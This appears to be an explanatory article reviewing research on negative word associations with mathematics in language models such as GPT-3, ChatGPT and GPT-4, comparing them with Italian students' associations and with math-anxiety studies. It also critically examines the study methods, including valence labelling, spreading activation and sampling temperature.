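# Negative associations with mathematics in language models: evidence, origins and the question of reinforcement

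## What is a negative association with mathematics, in people and in language models?

A negative association with mathematics is a link between mathematics and a word that people rate as unpleasant, such as "boring" or "difficult". Psychologists find such links when they ask school students for the first words that "math" brings to mind. Since 2023, researchers have also found them in the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Cognitive network science reveals bias in GPT-3, ChatGPT, and GPT-4*, Abramski, Citraro and colleagues (2023) instructed GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to list three words for "math" and score each one from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They repeated the instruction until they had at least 159 responses. The words GPT-3 listed included "boring", "difficult", "tedious", "frustrating" and "exasperating".

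If a teenager produced that list, it would be fair evidence of dislike. It is less obvious what the list is evidence of when a language model produces it, and the answer depends on how language models come to produce words.

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. In the first stage of training, it makes predictions throughout an enormous collection of writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal settings when a prediction is wrong. The settings come to encode which words tend to follow which others, such as "four" after "two plus two makes" or, if enough of the writing complains about math, "boring" after "math is". Developers then turn the model into a chatbot through a second stage, chat training, in which they teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of, largely by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters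 prefer.

The program usually draws at random from the more likely continuations, so the same instruction can produce different words on different runs. This variation allowed Abramski and colleagues to compare the runs with the answers of a group of students, although all 159 runs came from the same program rather than from different individuals.

### Association, attitude, stereotype and anxiety

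People who talk about a model that "dislikes math" tend to run four things together.

A word association is only a link between words, such as "math" calling up "boring". A teacher who has loved mathematics for forty years, but has heard pupils call it boring on most days, may well say "boring" when asked for the first word that comes to mind. An attitude is a person's own evaluation of the subject, and this teacher's is warm. A stereotype is a belief shared across a group, for instance that mathematics is dry and only suits a certain sort of person. The teacher knows the stereotype without believing it. In the University of Trento's *Interview with Massimo Stella*, Stella, a psychologist there and a co-author of the GPT-3 study, calls the negative view of mathematics a "very common stereotype" about a subject that is in itself neither negative nor positive. Math anxiety is tension and worry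 that mathematics sets off in a person.

Researchers disagree about whether math anxiety is an attitude, since anxiety is mostly a matter of feeling and an attitude mostly a matter of judgement. Dowker (2026) describes this debate in the review *Mathematics anxiety* and counts math anxiety as an attitude, on the view that attitudes include feelings. Lunardon, Artemenko and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Just Anxiety*, reserve "math attitudes" for people's beliefs about their own ability, because among 837 students at the University of Tübingen, those beliefs were much more closely associated than anxiety with the choice between degree programmes with more or less mathematics. Earlier work that they review found a group of children who were anxious about mathematics in general but liked it, thought they were good at it, and outperformed the other children.

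If the four can occur separately in people, there is no reason to expect them to occur together in a language model. Prediction alone is enough to produce the association. The sentence "math is boring" occurs in complaints, in novels, and in leaflets by teachers who want to argue against it, so a model that predicts all this text well will link "math" with "boring" whatever the writers felt. Its output can also repeat a stereotype, a belief held by a group of people, without anything in the model that amounts to believing it. Abramski and colleagues call language models "psycho-social mirrors" for this reason.

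GPT-3 gave low scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, to mathematics and to many of the words around it. These scores are also predicted text, though they may look like something more. One would expect a low score after "boring", whoever wrote the word.

Someone with a functional view of attitudes could object that this standard is too strict, because a system that reliably disparages mathematics across many tasks and wordings has a negative attitude in the only sense that matters, even if prediction produced it. That position is reasonable, but three words and three numbers in reply to one instruction would not establish such an attitude. When Abramski and colleagues write of a model's "perception" of mathematics, the term is best read as shorthand for a pattern in its answers.

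### What math anxiety is

Mathematics anxiety requires more than a negative evaluation of mathematics. Dowker uses Richardson and Suinn's 1972 definition, "a feeling of tension and anxiety that interferes with the manipulation of numbers" and with solving problems, in daily life as well as in class. This definition requires both a feeling and interference, and a list of unpleasant words associated with mathematics is not direct evidence of either.

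Psychologists mostly measure it by questionnaire. Ciringione, Franchino and colleagues (2025), in *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students*, used the Italian version of the Math Anxiety Scale, which Hunt and colleagues developed in Britain in 2011. Respondents read a series of situations and rate how anxious each would make them, from 1 ("not anxious at all") to 5 ("very anxious"). The situations fall under three facets:

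- Evaluation covers occasions on which somebody judges the person's mathematics, such as an exam or a question in front of the class.
- Everyday and social situations include splitting a bill, working out change and remembering a phone number.
- Passive observation means watching someone else solve a problem, or listening to a lesson, without having to do anything.

The scores for the three facets add up to a total score, which is meant to capture a lasting disposition to anxiety (trait anxiety) rather than anxiety at a given moment. Dowker points out that a person with a strong disposition may stay away from mathematics and so seldom feel anxious.

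Dowker warns that some people may overstate their anxiety on questionnaires because they think it normal to fear and dislike mathematics, while others may hide it for fear of looking weak or incompetent. So the stereotype can affect the scores even when the respondent is human. Bodily measures offer only a partial check, because heart rate and skin conductance have not consistently matched the questionnaires, though the stress hormone cortisol does somewhat better.

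In people, word associations and anxiety are somewhat related. Ciringione and colleagues found that psychology students who rated "math" low, and who rated "anxiety" more favourably and linked it to more words, tended to have higher total and evaluation anxiety scores. The same statistical models failed on students simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. This is some evidence that a language model can produce the words people associate with mathematics without the link between those associations and anxiety.

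### Avoidance and performance

Ciringione and colleagues describe how avoiding mathematics sustains the fear of it. Avoidance brings relief, which encourages more avoidance. A student who avoids the subject never has the uneventful encounters with it that would let the fear fade. The student's concept of mathematics continues to have few associations and becomes more negative. Some people then infer from their own avoidance that mathematics must be dangerous. Much of this account comes from research on anxiety disorders in general. Its extension to mathematics is plausible, but not every step has been proven.

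Students with more math anxiety also tend to do worse in math. Brunner, Preckel and colleagues (2026), in *High math anxiety is associated with lower math achievement across 90 countries*, pooled 452 representative samples collected between 1980 and 2022 and found an average correlation of −0.26 between math anxiety and achievement. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in anxiety are associated with about 7% of the variation in achievement. The link is close to universal. The correlation was weaker for worry than for the emotional side of anxiety or for anxiety's interference with thinking.

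Dowker concludes that the evidence best supports influence in both directions between mathematics anxiety and poor performance, so each can make the other worse. Anxiety discourages practice and takes up working memory, which holds the intermediate steps of a calculation. Performance tends to improve when researchers reduce students' anxiety at the time of the task. Several studies that followed pupils over the years also found that low scores predicted later anxiety.

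### How common it is

The broadest recent figures come from PISA, the test that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives to 15-year-olds around the world. The OECD's *Students’ predispositions to learning*, a chapter on the 2022 round, reports that 65% of students across member countries worried about getting poor marks in mathematics and 55% felt anxious about failing. Around 40% felt nervous, helpless or anxious while doing problems or homework, which is closer to anxiety about the subject itself. Anxiety had risen since 2012 in most participating countries, but not in Korea, Singapore or Thailand. Girls reported more anxiety than boys in most places, even among top performers. These figures predate the 2025 round, in which the OECD (2026) reported a sharp fall in mathematics performance.

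Studies that count only people with high anxiety report much lower figures. Dowker lists estimates of 2 to 6% and of 11% for secondary pupils, 17% for the general population and about 30% for a group of apprentices. *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, reviewing earlier work, reports that roughly 10 to 20% of adults have high math anxiety and over 90% have at least some. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because it takes far less anxiety to agree that one gets nervous over homework than to score above the cutoff on a full questionnaire, and each research team sets its own cutoff.

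In the same PISA round, however, 39% of students called mathematics one of their favourite subjects, a figure rarely mentioned in discussions of biased models. A model that accurately reflected the attitudes of 15-year-olds would therefore have to produce many positive words about mathematics as well as "boring".

### Italian students and researchers

The human baseline for associations themselves comes from Stella, de Nigris and colleagues (2019), in *Forma mentis networks quantify crucial differences in STEM perception* (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). They tested 159 final-year students at three Italian high schools, taking whole classes to get a mix of backgrounds and abilities. For comparison, they tested 59 researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, whom they met at international workshops.

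Each participant saw 50 cue words and typed three responses to each. Ten cues were the same for everyone, including "mathematics", "physics", "biology", "art" and "school". A computer drew the other forty at random from a pool of 390 words common on Wikipedia pages about science. Participants then rated all the cues and their own responses from 1 to 5. The researchers used these answers to build a network of words for each group, and labelled a word negative if the group had rated it clearly lower than the other words.

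The students rated mathematics and physics as negative and associated both with other negative words. Almost 43% of their associations with mathematics were negative. Yet they saw biology, university and science positively, although "science" was not a cue and appeared only in participants' responses. Mathematics and physics were the only negative words associated with "science". The researchers rated nearly all of the ten shared cues as positive, including mathematics and physics.

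When Abramski and colleagues went back to the student data for their comparison with GPT-3, they counted 46% of the words around mathematics as negative, 44% as neutral and 10% as positive, with an average rating of 1.8 for mathematics itself. Most of the negative words were names of mathematical tools, such as "derivative", "theorem" and "algorithm", rather than criticisms such as "boring". According to a standard dictionary of emotion words, 84% of the words around mathematics carry no emotion, and many were labelled negative only because these students gave them low ratings. Stella and colleagues suspect that students encounter these tools as dry techniques, cut off from any use, but say that the study cannot establish a cause.

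The comparison with researchers also has limits, because the researchers Stella and colleagues picked had chosen to work with quantitative methods and did the task in English, while the students did it in Italian. The researchers' answers show that a negative view of mathematics is far from universal, but not that more training would have changed the students' minds. The results also describe groups, and an individual student may differ greatly from the average.

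The inference from these associations to anxiety has the weakest support. Stella and colleagues used published ratings of how emotionally arousing words are, and found that negative words with mostly negative neighbours were rated more arousing than negative words in general. Words that are both unpleasant and arousing suggest stress. But the difference was barely significant even at a lenient threshold (p = 0.098, against a limit of 0.1), and the students did not complete an anxiety questionnaire.

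Gariboldi, Franchino and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts*, partly filled that gap. They added 62 high-school students from northern Italy and 316 psychology undergraduates, all of whom completed the Math Anxiety Scale. The student groups again framed science positively and mathematics and statistics more negatively, and the contrast was sharper among students with higher anxiety scores. The team recruited these volunteers through social media and word of mouth, so they do not represent Italian students at large. Stella is also an author of this study, the GPT-3 study and the one by Ciringione and colleagues. All four studies use the same basic method, and three draw on the same 159 students, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

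## How are a model's associations measured?

The studies of researchers, Italian students and GPT-3 all use the same procedure to build a behavioural forma mentis network (*forma mentis* is Latin for a cast of mind). This network links cue words to their associations, and each word has a label for how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Stella and colleagues first used the procedure with people, and Abramski and colleagues then adapted it for language models with few changes.

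### Building the network

The data come from a free association task, in which a person or model gives the first words that come to mind for a cue word. Abramski and colleagues used ten cues: "math", "physics", "science", "teacher", "scientist", "school", "biology", "art", "chemistry" and "STEM". For each cue, they used the instruction already described for "math", which asks for three words and a score for the "sentiment" each word inspires. They also asked the model to rate the cue itself, and discarded the roughly 5% of responses that repeated the cue.

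Next they put every word in lower case, corrected the spelling and cut words down to their stems, so that "equation" and "equations" counted as one. Then they linked each cue to all three of its responses, but did not link the responses to one another. They kept words that appeared only once.

The last step gives each word a valence label: negative, neutral or positive. A simple rule such as "below 3 is negative" would work badly, because the ratings bunch towards one end of the scale. Abramski and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test instead, which works on ranks. One pools every rating the model gave to any word, sorts them from lowest to highest and numbers them. If the word in question has n₁ ratings whose ranks add up to R₁, the other words have n₂ ratings whose ranks add up to R₂, and N is the total number of ratings, then

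H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × (R₁²/n₁ + R₂²/n₂) − 3(N + 1)

H is close to zero when the word's ratings are spread among the others like a random sample. When H exceeds about 2.71, a random sample would produce a value at least that high less than 10% of the time (p < 0.1). The word then gets a negative label if its ratings are lower than the rest, or a positive label if they are higher. All other words are neutral.

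Suppose "boring" received the ratings 1, 1 and 2, and all the other words together received 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Equal ratings share an average rank, so the ranks for "boring" are 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5, which add up to 6.5. The other ranks add up to 48.5. H comes to about 5.2, and "boring" is negative. (The usual correction for tied ratings raises H slightly, to 5.4.)

Abramski and colleagues set the significance threshold at 0.1, rather than the 0.05 many researchers would use, to catch more departures from neutrality in a fairly small sample. As a result, roughly one in ten neutral words will get a positive or negative label by chance. Labels are least reliable for words that the model produced only once or twice, because the test then uses only one or two ratings.

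### Semantic frames and valence auras

A concept's semantic frame is the set of words directly linked to it, and its valence aura is the most common label among those words. A word's own label depends only on its own ratings, so it can differ from the word's aura.

Here is an invented case. A model responds to "math" 100 times, which gives 300 words, and rates "math" itself at 3.1 on average. That is close to its ratings for everything else, so "math" is neutral. The 300 words turn out to be eight different ones:

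| Word | Times produced | Average rating | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| number | 120 | 3.3 | neutral |
| logic | 60 | 4.4 | positive |
| calculator | 50 | 3.2 | neutral |
| equation | 30 | 2.1 | negative |
| algebra | 20 | 2.0 | negative |
| boring | 10 | 1.3 | negative |
| difficult | 6 | 1.7 | negative |
| exam | 4 | 1.5 | negative |

Five of the eight words are negative, so "math" has a negative aura despite its neutral label. But those five words account for only 70 of the 300 answers, or 23%. The aura counts each different word once, so "exam", which came up four times, counts as much as "number", which came up 120 times. A model's frame for "math" can therefore be half negative without half of its answers being negative.

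Two further measures compare frames and describe their structure. The Jaccard overlap of two frames A and B is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a group of students produced "number", "equation", "boring", "difficult", "theorem" and "problem", they would share four words with the invented model. The two frames would contain ten different words in total, so the overlap would be 0.4. Differences in size lower the score. A frame of 40 words that lies entirely inside a frame of 120 scores only 0.33.

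The clustering coefficient is the share of possible links among a concept's neighbours that actually exist. For a concept with k neighbours and E links among them,

C = 2E / (k(k − 1))

A high value means that many of the words linked to "math" are also linked to each other. The eight words above could form 28 pairs, but because responses are linked only to cues, a pair can be linked only if one of its words was a cue. If "logic" had also been a cue and had received the responses "number" and "algebra", E would be 2 and C about 0.07. The coefficient therefore depends heavily on which cues the researchers picked, so comparing it makes sense only between networks built from the same cues.

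### Spreading activation

A semantic frame includes only the words linked directly to the cue, but indirect links may matter too. For example, a network could link "math" to "exam" and "exam" to "dread" without linking "math" to "dread". Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, measured indirect links by simulating how activation spreads through a much larger network.

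That requires associations to far more than ten cues. For people, they come from the Small World of Words, which has 100 sets of three responses to each of 12,282 English cues. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) built the counterpart for models in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* by giving the same cues, 100 times each, to three fairly small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku). Their instruction included a sample answer ("water, beach, sun" for "sea") and did not ask for ratings. After cleaning, each dataset had 11,545 cues and more than three million responses.

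People produced 116,640 different responses, Llama 105,367, Mistral 41,369 and Haiku 15,275. Some of these responses were noise. Mistral often responded with "input", "output" or "association", apparently picked up from the instruction, and one person entered "accidentally pressed enter instead of no more associations". To remove most of this noise, the researchers dropped words missing from WordNet, a large English dictionary database, and links that occurred only once. This left 24,308 words and 317,344 links in the human network, and 15,596 words and 64,599 links in Haiku's.

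The simulation borrows from a theory of human memory, in which hearing "hospital" partly activates "doctor" and so makes it easier to recognise. The researchers place a quantity of activation on one word. At every step each word keeps half of its activation and passes the other half to its neighbours, in proportion to the strength of the links. If aₜ(i) is the activation of word i at step t, wᵢⱼ the strength of its link with word j, and sⱼ the total strength of all of j's links, then

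aₜ₊₁(i) = ½ aₜ(i) + ½ Σⱼ aₜ(j) wᵢⱼ / sⱼ

If "math" starts with 100 units of activation and has links of strength 40 to "number" and 10 to "boring", then after one step "math" has 50 units, "number" 40 and "boring" 10. At the next step, "boring" passes 5 of its units to its neighbours, including some back to "math". The process runs for twice the number of steps between the two most distant words in the network. Well-connected words collect activation wherever it starts, so the researchers rescale the results to remove that advantage.

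Some outside evidence supports the simulation. Earlier work found that simulated activation correlates with how quickly people recognise a word after seeing another, first in networks built from human responses and later in networks built from model responses.

Abramski and colleagues applied the method to gender, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and American political parties. The human network and all three model networks contained gender stereotypes, connecting "feminine" more strongly with "compassionate" and "masculine" more strongly with "forceful" than the reverse pairings. The effect was largest in the human network and smallest in Mistral's. On religion, "muslim" had relatively unpleasant associations in the human network and more pleasant ones in all three model networks. On sexual orientation, the human network had almost no differences in pleasantness between groups, while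 the model networks had clear ones. A model may therefore lack a human bias, or have it at a different strength or even in the opposite direction.

The results for political parties are less secure, because two common ways of rescaling gave different answers. With one, the human network linked both joy and sadness more strongly to Republicans. The researchers found this odd and preferred the other, which fitted a theory that opposite emotions should attach to opposite parties. They are open about this, but since they chose the method partly because of this result, the result is weak support for the method. Both ways of rescaling gave the same patterns for gender, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation.

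They did not test mathematics, though it would be easy to activate "math", "art" and "biology" in turn and see whether activation from "math" spreads more to words that people rate as unpleasant. The model responses are public on Zenodo and GitHub, and the list of nearly 12,000 English cues very probably includes "math" or "mathematics". However, the files contain no ratings from the models, so by themselves they could supply a semantic frame for "math" but not a valence aura.

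### How much do repeated answers add?

Since repeated responses all come from the same model, they may vary much less than the responses of a hundred people. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, measured how much variety repeated sampling produces. They gave each of 490 cues from the Small World of Words 100 times to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen 2.5 32B, counting only the first word of each response. For "beach", people gave 30 different first words, Mistral gave 17, Llama gave 4, and Qwen gave only "sand", which 47% of people also gave.

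Much depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest words. If "number" is nine times as likely as "boring" at temperature 1, it is only three times as likely at temperature 2, and about 23 times as likely at 0.7, the setting for GPT-3 in the forma mentis study. Rodriguez and colleagues found these average numbers of different first words per cue:

| Respondent | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
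|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The figure for people is 38.4. Raising the temperature brings the two smaller models close to it but makes their words less typical of people. Rodriguez and colleagues scored each word by the share of people who gave it, expressed in standard deviations above the average for that cue's human responses. People's own first words scored 1.67 on average. Mistral's score fell from 1.50 at temperature 1 to 0.63 at temperature 2, while Qwen's stayed near 2.5 throughout, reflecting a strong tendency to give the most popular answers. No model at any setting matched both the variety and the typicality of human responses. The researchers think model size explains the contrast, but they tested only one large model, so something else about Qwen could be responsible.

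Temperature can change the aura in a forma mentis network, because a higher temperature lets in rare words and a rare word counts as much as a common one. In the invented example, lowering the temperature might remove "exam", "difficult" and "boring", leaving two negative words out of five and a tie between negative and neutral. A difference between two models' auras could therefore come from the sampling settings. Differences in variety between people and the three models in the large dataset could also come from the temperature, which the dataset's makers did not report. Rodriguez and colleagues asked them for it without success, and suspect from their own trials that it was not 1.

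Separate runs are independent draws from one model's probabilities, so researchers can use the significance test to check whether that model, with that instruction, rates "boring" lower than other words. The test does not measure variation between respondents, because the model is the only respondent. Researchers can also make even a trivial difference in ratings significant by running the model enough times.

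A model's output can also be very sensitive to changes in the wording of the instruction, as Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) warn in the journal version of the dataset paper. The models received a single forma mentis instruction to give associations and rate them, whereas the Italian students typed their associations first and rated them afterwards. The word "sentiment" was therefore already in the text when the model produced its associations, which could have made emotional words such as "frustrating" more likely. Responses to "math" in the large public dataset would be a useful check because the instruction used there never mentions feelings, although its sample answer of three plain nouns probably encourages more plain nouns.

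### What do the ratings and labels mean?

A negative label means that a model rated a word lower than its other words, not necessarily that it rated the word as unpleasant. If a model rates nearly every word 5 and consistently rates "math" 4, "math" will be labeled negative. The label also depends on which other words are in the pool. In the GPT-3 study, they all came from ten cues about school, science and art. Adding "war" and "disease" to the cues would have introduced many low ratings and made mathematics look better by comparison.

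The relative label has one clear advantage over raw averages, because it cancels a model's general tendency to rate words high or low. If a model rates every word a point too low, "math" and its comparison words drop together and the label stays the same. But if two models give "math" raw average ratings of 2 and 3, the models may differ in their associations with mathematics or only in how they use the scale.

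To separate these possibilities, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, collected 74.9 million ratings from ten openly available models. The ratings covered more than 100,000 words and 14 scales, including valence, concreteness and humour, though not every word appeared on every scale. They treated each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + word + model + (word × model) + noise

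The "word" term is the part of a rating that all the models share, and the "model" term is a model's general tendency to rate high or low. The "word × model" term is the part of a model's rating of a particular word that the other two terms don't explain. An association with mathematics specific to one model would appear in this term. It made up 16.9% of the variation on average across the 14 scales, and 4.8% for valence, the lowest share of any scale.

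So these models largely agree on which words are pleasant, and a low rating for "boring" reveals little about the particular model that gave it. "Math" could still be an exception, since an average over thousands of words cannot rule that out. Kriegmair and Wulff also asked for one rating at a time, whereas under the forma mentis instruction a model gives three words and their ratings together, so a 1 for "boring" could lower the rating of "equation" right after it.

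Abramski and colleagues also looked up the words from their models in a published dictionary of human valence and arousal ratings, which sometimes disagreed with the models. For instance, ChatGPT rated "algebra" low, but the dictionary does not list it as negative. They consider this a strength of the method because it captures a particular respondent's outlook. That is fair for students, who may well dislike algebra more than the general public does. For a model, one would first want to check that the low rating persists when the prompt is reworded.

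### Comparing human and model associations

Model responses should at least resemble human responses if they are used as evidence about an attitude like a student's. Two recent comparisons suggest that the resemblance is only partial.

In *The truth is no diaper*, Vintar and Javoršek (2025) asked three models for three associations to each of 40 emotional Slovenian words, half pleasant and half unpleasant. The overlap with human responses was 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18% for Llama 3.3 and 14% for GaMS, a model trained further on Slovenian. Even two sets of human responses rarely overlap by more than 40%, so a model that responded as people do would also score well below 100%.

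The more relevant finding for mathematics is that the models responded to unpleasant cues more negatively than people did. On a scale from 0 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive), people's responses averaged 0.37, while the three models' averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.29. Negative words made up 58% of the models' responses, compared with 47% of people's. Vintar and Javoršek suggest this is because people often respond with an opposite, such as "life" for "death", while the models almost never do. If so, a model could give more negative responses than people to a cue it treats as negative without being more biased against the thing itself. The researchers say that forty cue words are too few to generalise from. The words were also chosen for their strong emotional tone, which "math" lacks for most people.

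Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, compared the Small World of Words with the responses of Mistral, Llama and Haiku, using cues related to personality, stereotypes and morality. Fewer than half of the words in the networks were common to people and any one model, but the words fell into similar groups more often than chance would predict. They then tried to predict how pleasant people find a word from the ratings of other words with similar associations. This worked to some extent with every dataset, which supports the idea behind the valence aura, that a word's associations carry information about its tone. Human associations predicted the ratings best, followed by Mistral's, while Llama's did worst. A model's associations are therefore a poorer guide to how people feel about a word, although human associations would be expected to have an advantage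 in predicting human ratings.

Psychologists have decades of evidence linking free association to how human memory works. Abramski and colleagues acknowledge that this link is mostly absent for language models, which learn from the combined text of many authors and may not organise words as human memory does. They therefore advise caution in comparing models with people, and present their study mainly as a comparison between models given the same instruction.

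A measure of association is most useful if it predicts what a model does in ordinary use. Abramski and colleagues review studies in which bias measured from a model's internal word representations did not reliably match its behaviour in practical tasks. They expect associations taken from a model's output to match behaviour better, and cite one study in which they did, but say it is still uncertain how far free associations predict behaviour in real settings. A model that lists "boring" for "math" might still explain fractions to a child with patience and good humour.

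## What did the first study of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 find?

In the spring of 2023, Abramski and colleagues gave the free association task to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo (the model behind ChatGPT) and the newly released GPT-4. They used the ten cue words and the instruction already described, and collected at least 159 responses to each cue to match the number of Italian students. Some later studies tell a model to answer as a student of a certain age and background, but Abramski and colleagues assigned no role because they wanted to see what the models produce by default. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, so the results may not hold for today's chatbots.

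The team posted a preprint in May 2023 and published the journal version in June, under almost the same title. Both versions have the same figures for "math":

| | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of "math" (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Label of "math" | negative | negative | neutral | negative |
| Different words associated with it | 30 | 134 | 149 | 48 |
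| Negative words | 61% | 50% | 10% | 46% |
| Neutral words | 33% | 32% | 53% | 44% |
| Positive words | 6% | 18% | 37% | 10% |
| Words not in an emotion dictionary | 37% | 56% | 74% | 84% |

Each distinct word counts once in the percentages, no matter how often it appeared. The last row is a rough measure of technical vocabulary, since terms such as "equation" usually have no entry in a dictionary of emotion words.

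### The words for mathematics

GPT-3 produced only 30 different words in about 480 answers, and only about two of those words were positive. The others included complaints such as "boring" and "tedious", and GPT-3 also gave low ratings to "equation" and "formula".

ChatGPT's words included "stressful", "complicated", "overwhelming" and "dreadful". It also produced many more technical terms, such as "fractions", "percentages" and "exponentials", and rated most of them low. The published shares imply that about 40 of its 67 negative words were missing from the emotion dictionary, compared with 5 of GPT-3's 18 and 17 of the students' 22. GPT-3's negative words were therefore mostly emotional, while ChatGPT came closer to the students' pattern, in which most were technical terms.

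GPT-4 rated "math" slightly above the middle of the scale, and its positive words outnumbered its negative ones by almost four to one. It still produced "frustrating", "anxiety", "fearful", "intimidating", "confusing" and "struggle". The number of different negative words fell only slightly, from about 18 for GPT-3 to about 15 for GPT-4. Their share fell from 61% to 10% mainly because GPT-4 added well over a hundred neutral and positive words. These shares do not show how often GPT-4 gave each word, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely a user was to get "frustrating" on a single try. The rise in the rating of "math", from 1.8 to 3.3, is better evidence of a change because it does not depend on the size of the vocabulary.

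All of these labels come from the models' own ratings, so Abramski and colleagues also looked up how pleasant and how arousing people find the same words. Several of GPT-3's words for "math" were both unpleasant and arousing, a combination that psychologists associate with anxiety, while most of its words for "science" were pleasant and calm. ChatGPT's words for "math" ranged from calm to alarming. The contrast between mathematics and science therefore does not depend only on the models' ratings.

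The growth in vocabulary is harder to interpret. Abramski and colleagues take it as a sign of more advanced models with a richer picture of mathematics. However, they report a temperature only for GPT-3 (0.7), and a higher temperature for the other models could explain part of the increase from 30 words to 134. The comparison by Rodriguez and colleagues also showed that bigger models do not always give more varied answers.

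The students' figure of 48 words also depends on how links are counted. In a later count for the same 159 students, Gariboldi and colleagues found 100 words linked to mathematics. They included associations that only one student made, and also counted a link when a student responded "mathematics" to another cue. GPT-4's count of 149 is modestly higher than this one.

The journal abstract says that the models associate math with negative concepts "in 6 cases out of 10", and that newer versions have perceptions five times richer. The 6 in 10 matches only GPT-3's 61%. The factor of five compares GPT-4's vocabulary with GPT-3's, but GPT-4 had only about three times as many words as the students and 11% more than ChatGPT. In the body of the paper, Abramski and colleagues write that ChatGPT gave "almost twice as many" words for math as GPT-3, but their table shows more than four times as many.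 The table is probably right, because it fits the factor of five in the abstract.

### Mathematics compared with the other cues

GPT-3 rated "math", "school" and "teacher" clearly below its other words, and it rated none of the ten cues clearly above them. Its words for "school" included "dull", "unenjoyable" and "bored" alongside "knowledge" and "education", and its words for "teacher" ranged from "authoritarian" and "know-it-all" to "caring" and "mentor". So GPT-3's negative associations were partly about schooling in general. "Art" had no such negative associations, and 68% of the words around it were neutral.

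GPT-3's associations with "science" were much more favorable than those with "math". Most were neutral or positive, such as "data", "method" and "discover", but a small group included "hard", "boring", "complicated" and "physics". When given "physics" as the cue, GPT-3 rated it as neutral but associated it with "hard", "difficult" and "complicated".

GPT-3 gave "poison", "pungent" and "acrid" as negative words for chemistry. These describe substances that chemists study, so they don't imply a dislike of chemistry lessons. Many of its negative words for mathematics, such as "tedious", instead describe someone's experience of the subject.

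ChatGPT's negative associations were more specific to mathematics. It rated four of the ten cues as positive, including "physics", which the Italian students had rated as negative. It associated "teacher" mostly with care and support, but also with a few words such as "strict" and "harsh". "School" was mixed, and its negative associations included "algebra", "detention" and "cafeteria food". "STEM" had mostly positive associations, such as "innovation" and "progress", but "math" was among the negative ones. The few negative words around "science" mostly concerned its theoretical and mathematical side. Stella and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the students, who liked science but not the mathematics in it.

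Abramski and colleagues report GPT-4 results only for "math", "physics" and "school", not for "science", "teacher" or "art". "Physics" was neutral with many positive associations, and its negative words, such as "chaos" and "nuclear", came from the subject matter. Words about fear and frustration persisted for "math" but not for "physics". "School" remained mixed, with "exam", "anxiety", "boredom" and, for the first time, "bullying".

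### Did all three models frame mathematics negatively?

Later papers often simplify these results. Ciringione and colleagues, for example, write that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "all framed math in negative terms", citing the link from "math" to "boring". This is right for GPT-3 and ChatGPT but wrong for GPT-4, which rated mathematics as neutral and associated it with far more positive words than negative ones. Stella co-wrote both papers, so the error is not an outsider's misreading.

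The simplification goes back to the 2023 paper itself. The paper reports that only 10% of GPT-4's words for math were negative, but a few paragraphs later its discussion opens by saying that "even GPT-4" frames math, school and teachers with strongly negative associations. *Cognitive Network Science Unveils Affective Bias*, a short conference summary by Abramski, Citraro and colleagues (2024), also begins with the general finding that language models have negative perceptions of math, and only then adds that GPT-4 had fewer negative associations than the older models or the students.

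The results also don't show that GPT-4's associations were mostly positive. Abramski and colleagues call its frame for "math" positive, but 53% of the words in it were neutral, which makes the frame neutral by their own definition, based on the most common label. They may have compared only the positive and negative words, a rule that Stella and colleagues also give in the 2019 study. Some words may have been labelled neutral only because they came up too rarely for the test to label them otherwise.

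The link from "math" to "boring" is best documented for GPT-3, since Abramski and colleagues list "boring" among its associations. In their discussion, they also describe ChatGPT as framing math as boring and frustrating, but the words they quote from ChatGPT and GPT-4 have more to do with stress and fear than with boredom. This difference matters for the comparison with math anxiety, because boredom and fear are different problems for students.

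### Is a negative association a bias?

Abramski and colleagues assume that mathematics is a neutral concept. If so, unpleasant associations with it are a bias that the models have learned from people, and developers should aim for models that treat mathematics neutrally. The researchers define bias in language models as a distortion of reality that favours certain groups or ideas, perpetuates stereotypes or makes incorrect assumptions.

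The negative words may not distort anything. Many people find mathematics difficult, so "difficult" may be true of their experience. Abramski and colleagues accept a similar explanation for chemistry, attributing its negative words to the unpleasant things that chemists deal with. If "poison" can be a fair association for chemistry, "difficult" might be a fair one for mathematics, and we can't tell from a low rating whether it is.

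If neutrality is the standard, GPT-4's associations are also biased, in favour of mathematics. Abramski and colleagues do not discuss this. They treat the associations as an improvement and note with approval that they are closer to researchers' positive views. This suggests that their real concern is harm to students rather than departure from neutrality. I think that concern is reasonable, but it needs evidence about students.

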